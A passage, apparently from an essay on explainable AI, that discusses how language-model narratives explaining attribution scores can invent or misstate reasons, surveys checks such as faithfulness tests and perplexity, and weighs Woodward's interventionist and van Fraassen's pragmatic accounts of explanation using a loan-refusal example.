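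Asking a language model to explain a score is most dangerous when the score is correct but misleading. In the breakfast simulation, a larger breakfast lowered the estimated risk of diabetes only because it helped the model interpret the glucose reading. A language model asked to explain that score could easily write that a good breakfast keeps blood sugar steady, which would give the reader a false medical claim with a plausible mechanism.

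Checks on these stories tend to compare them with the scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a program that extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from a story and reports any mismatch with the SHAP table. If it finds none, it labels the story "100% faithful". A story could pass this check and still contain an invented reason, because the check covers only rank, sign and value.

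Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to test the reasons too, using a measure called perplexity. If a language model gives the successive pieces of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A surprising sentence has high perplexity. For one language model, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". Perplexity might help detect some absurd reasons, though the researchers warn that it is less clear-cut in practice. It can't detect familiar but irrelevant reasons, which readers are most likely to believe.

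Stories written to explain attribution scores sometimes get the scores themselves wrong. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. The language models made some plausible but false statements, and certain feature values tended to trigger them. Those values were more common in some social groups, so those groups got less accurate explanations.

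The researchers also varied whether the language model was given traits such as sex or race, which the decision model had not used. With these traits, the language model gave less explanation to some groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described their cases more negatively. Withholding the traits mostly removed these differences, and using a more accurate language model removed the differences in accuracy. A lender that uses such stories would need to take both steps and still check the reasons in them.

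### Must an explanation say what would happen under intervention?

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation must do. According to James Woodward, it must include a generalisation about how the outcome depends on something else. The generalisation must be at least roughly true, fit what actually happened, and correctly describe how the outcome would differ under some intervention.

The constructed loan model's formula meets this standard for the applicant's score, but her Shapley values do not, because the value of 10 for card use understates how much a change in card use would affect the score. A heatmap also falls short because it marks a region without showing how the output would change if the region looked different.

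Others judge an explanation by whether it serves the recipient's purpose. They can appeal to Bas van Fraassen, who argued that an explanation answers a why-question, and that context determines which contrast matters and what is relevant. On this view, LIME's picture of the snow behind the wolf was a good explanation for someone deciding whether to trust the classifier, even though it contained no rule about snow.

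An explanation can meet Woodward's standard and still not be useful. A large neural network written out as a formula gives the output for every possible input, but a refused borrower could do nothing with it. The standard also doesn't specify which system we are intervening on. The sentence about Tom's office plant has the right form for a claim about the AI system. It would have been true of a real system that behaved that way, but it could still have led people to recommend the plant.

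An explanation isn't good enough if its only purpose is to make a refusal feel sensible, since a fluent invention can do that. Someone who judges explanations by their purpose can reply that the applicant really wants to get a loan or find a mistake, but then the explanation has to be right about something. If she wants the loan, she needs to know what effect an intervention in her life would have. She needs much less information if she is only checking her records for a wrong entry.

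The recipient's purpose is a good guide to which question the explanation should answer, and therefore to which system it must describe, but not to whether the answer is true. When the recipient wants to change an outcome, Woodward is right that the explanation must describe what would happen under an intervention.

A reader can also understand an explanation correctly without gaining evidence for further causal claims. Suppose the lender writes that a missed payment raised the applicant's risk score, and she understands and believes exactly that. Her belief is true, but the explanation gives her no evidence that paying on time would have got her the loan, or that missed payments cause default.

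Grice's account suggests that the lender is responsible for more than the literal meaning of its sentence if it can foresee that applicants will take the first reason listed as the decisive one. Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that the lender should both correct that likely inference and answer the question behind it. In this case, it would tell the applicant that it would have refused her even without the missed payment, and that the model would have approved her if her card use had not been high or her credit history had not been short.
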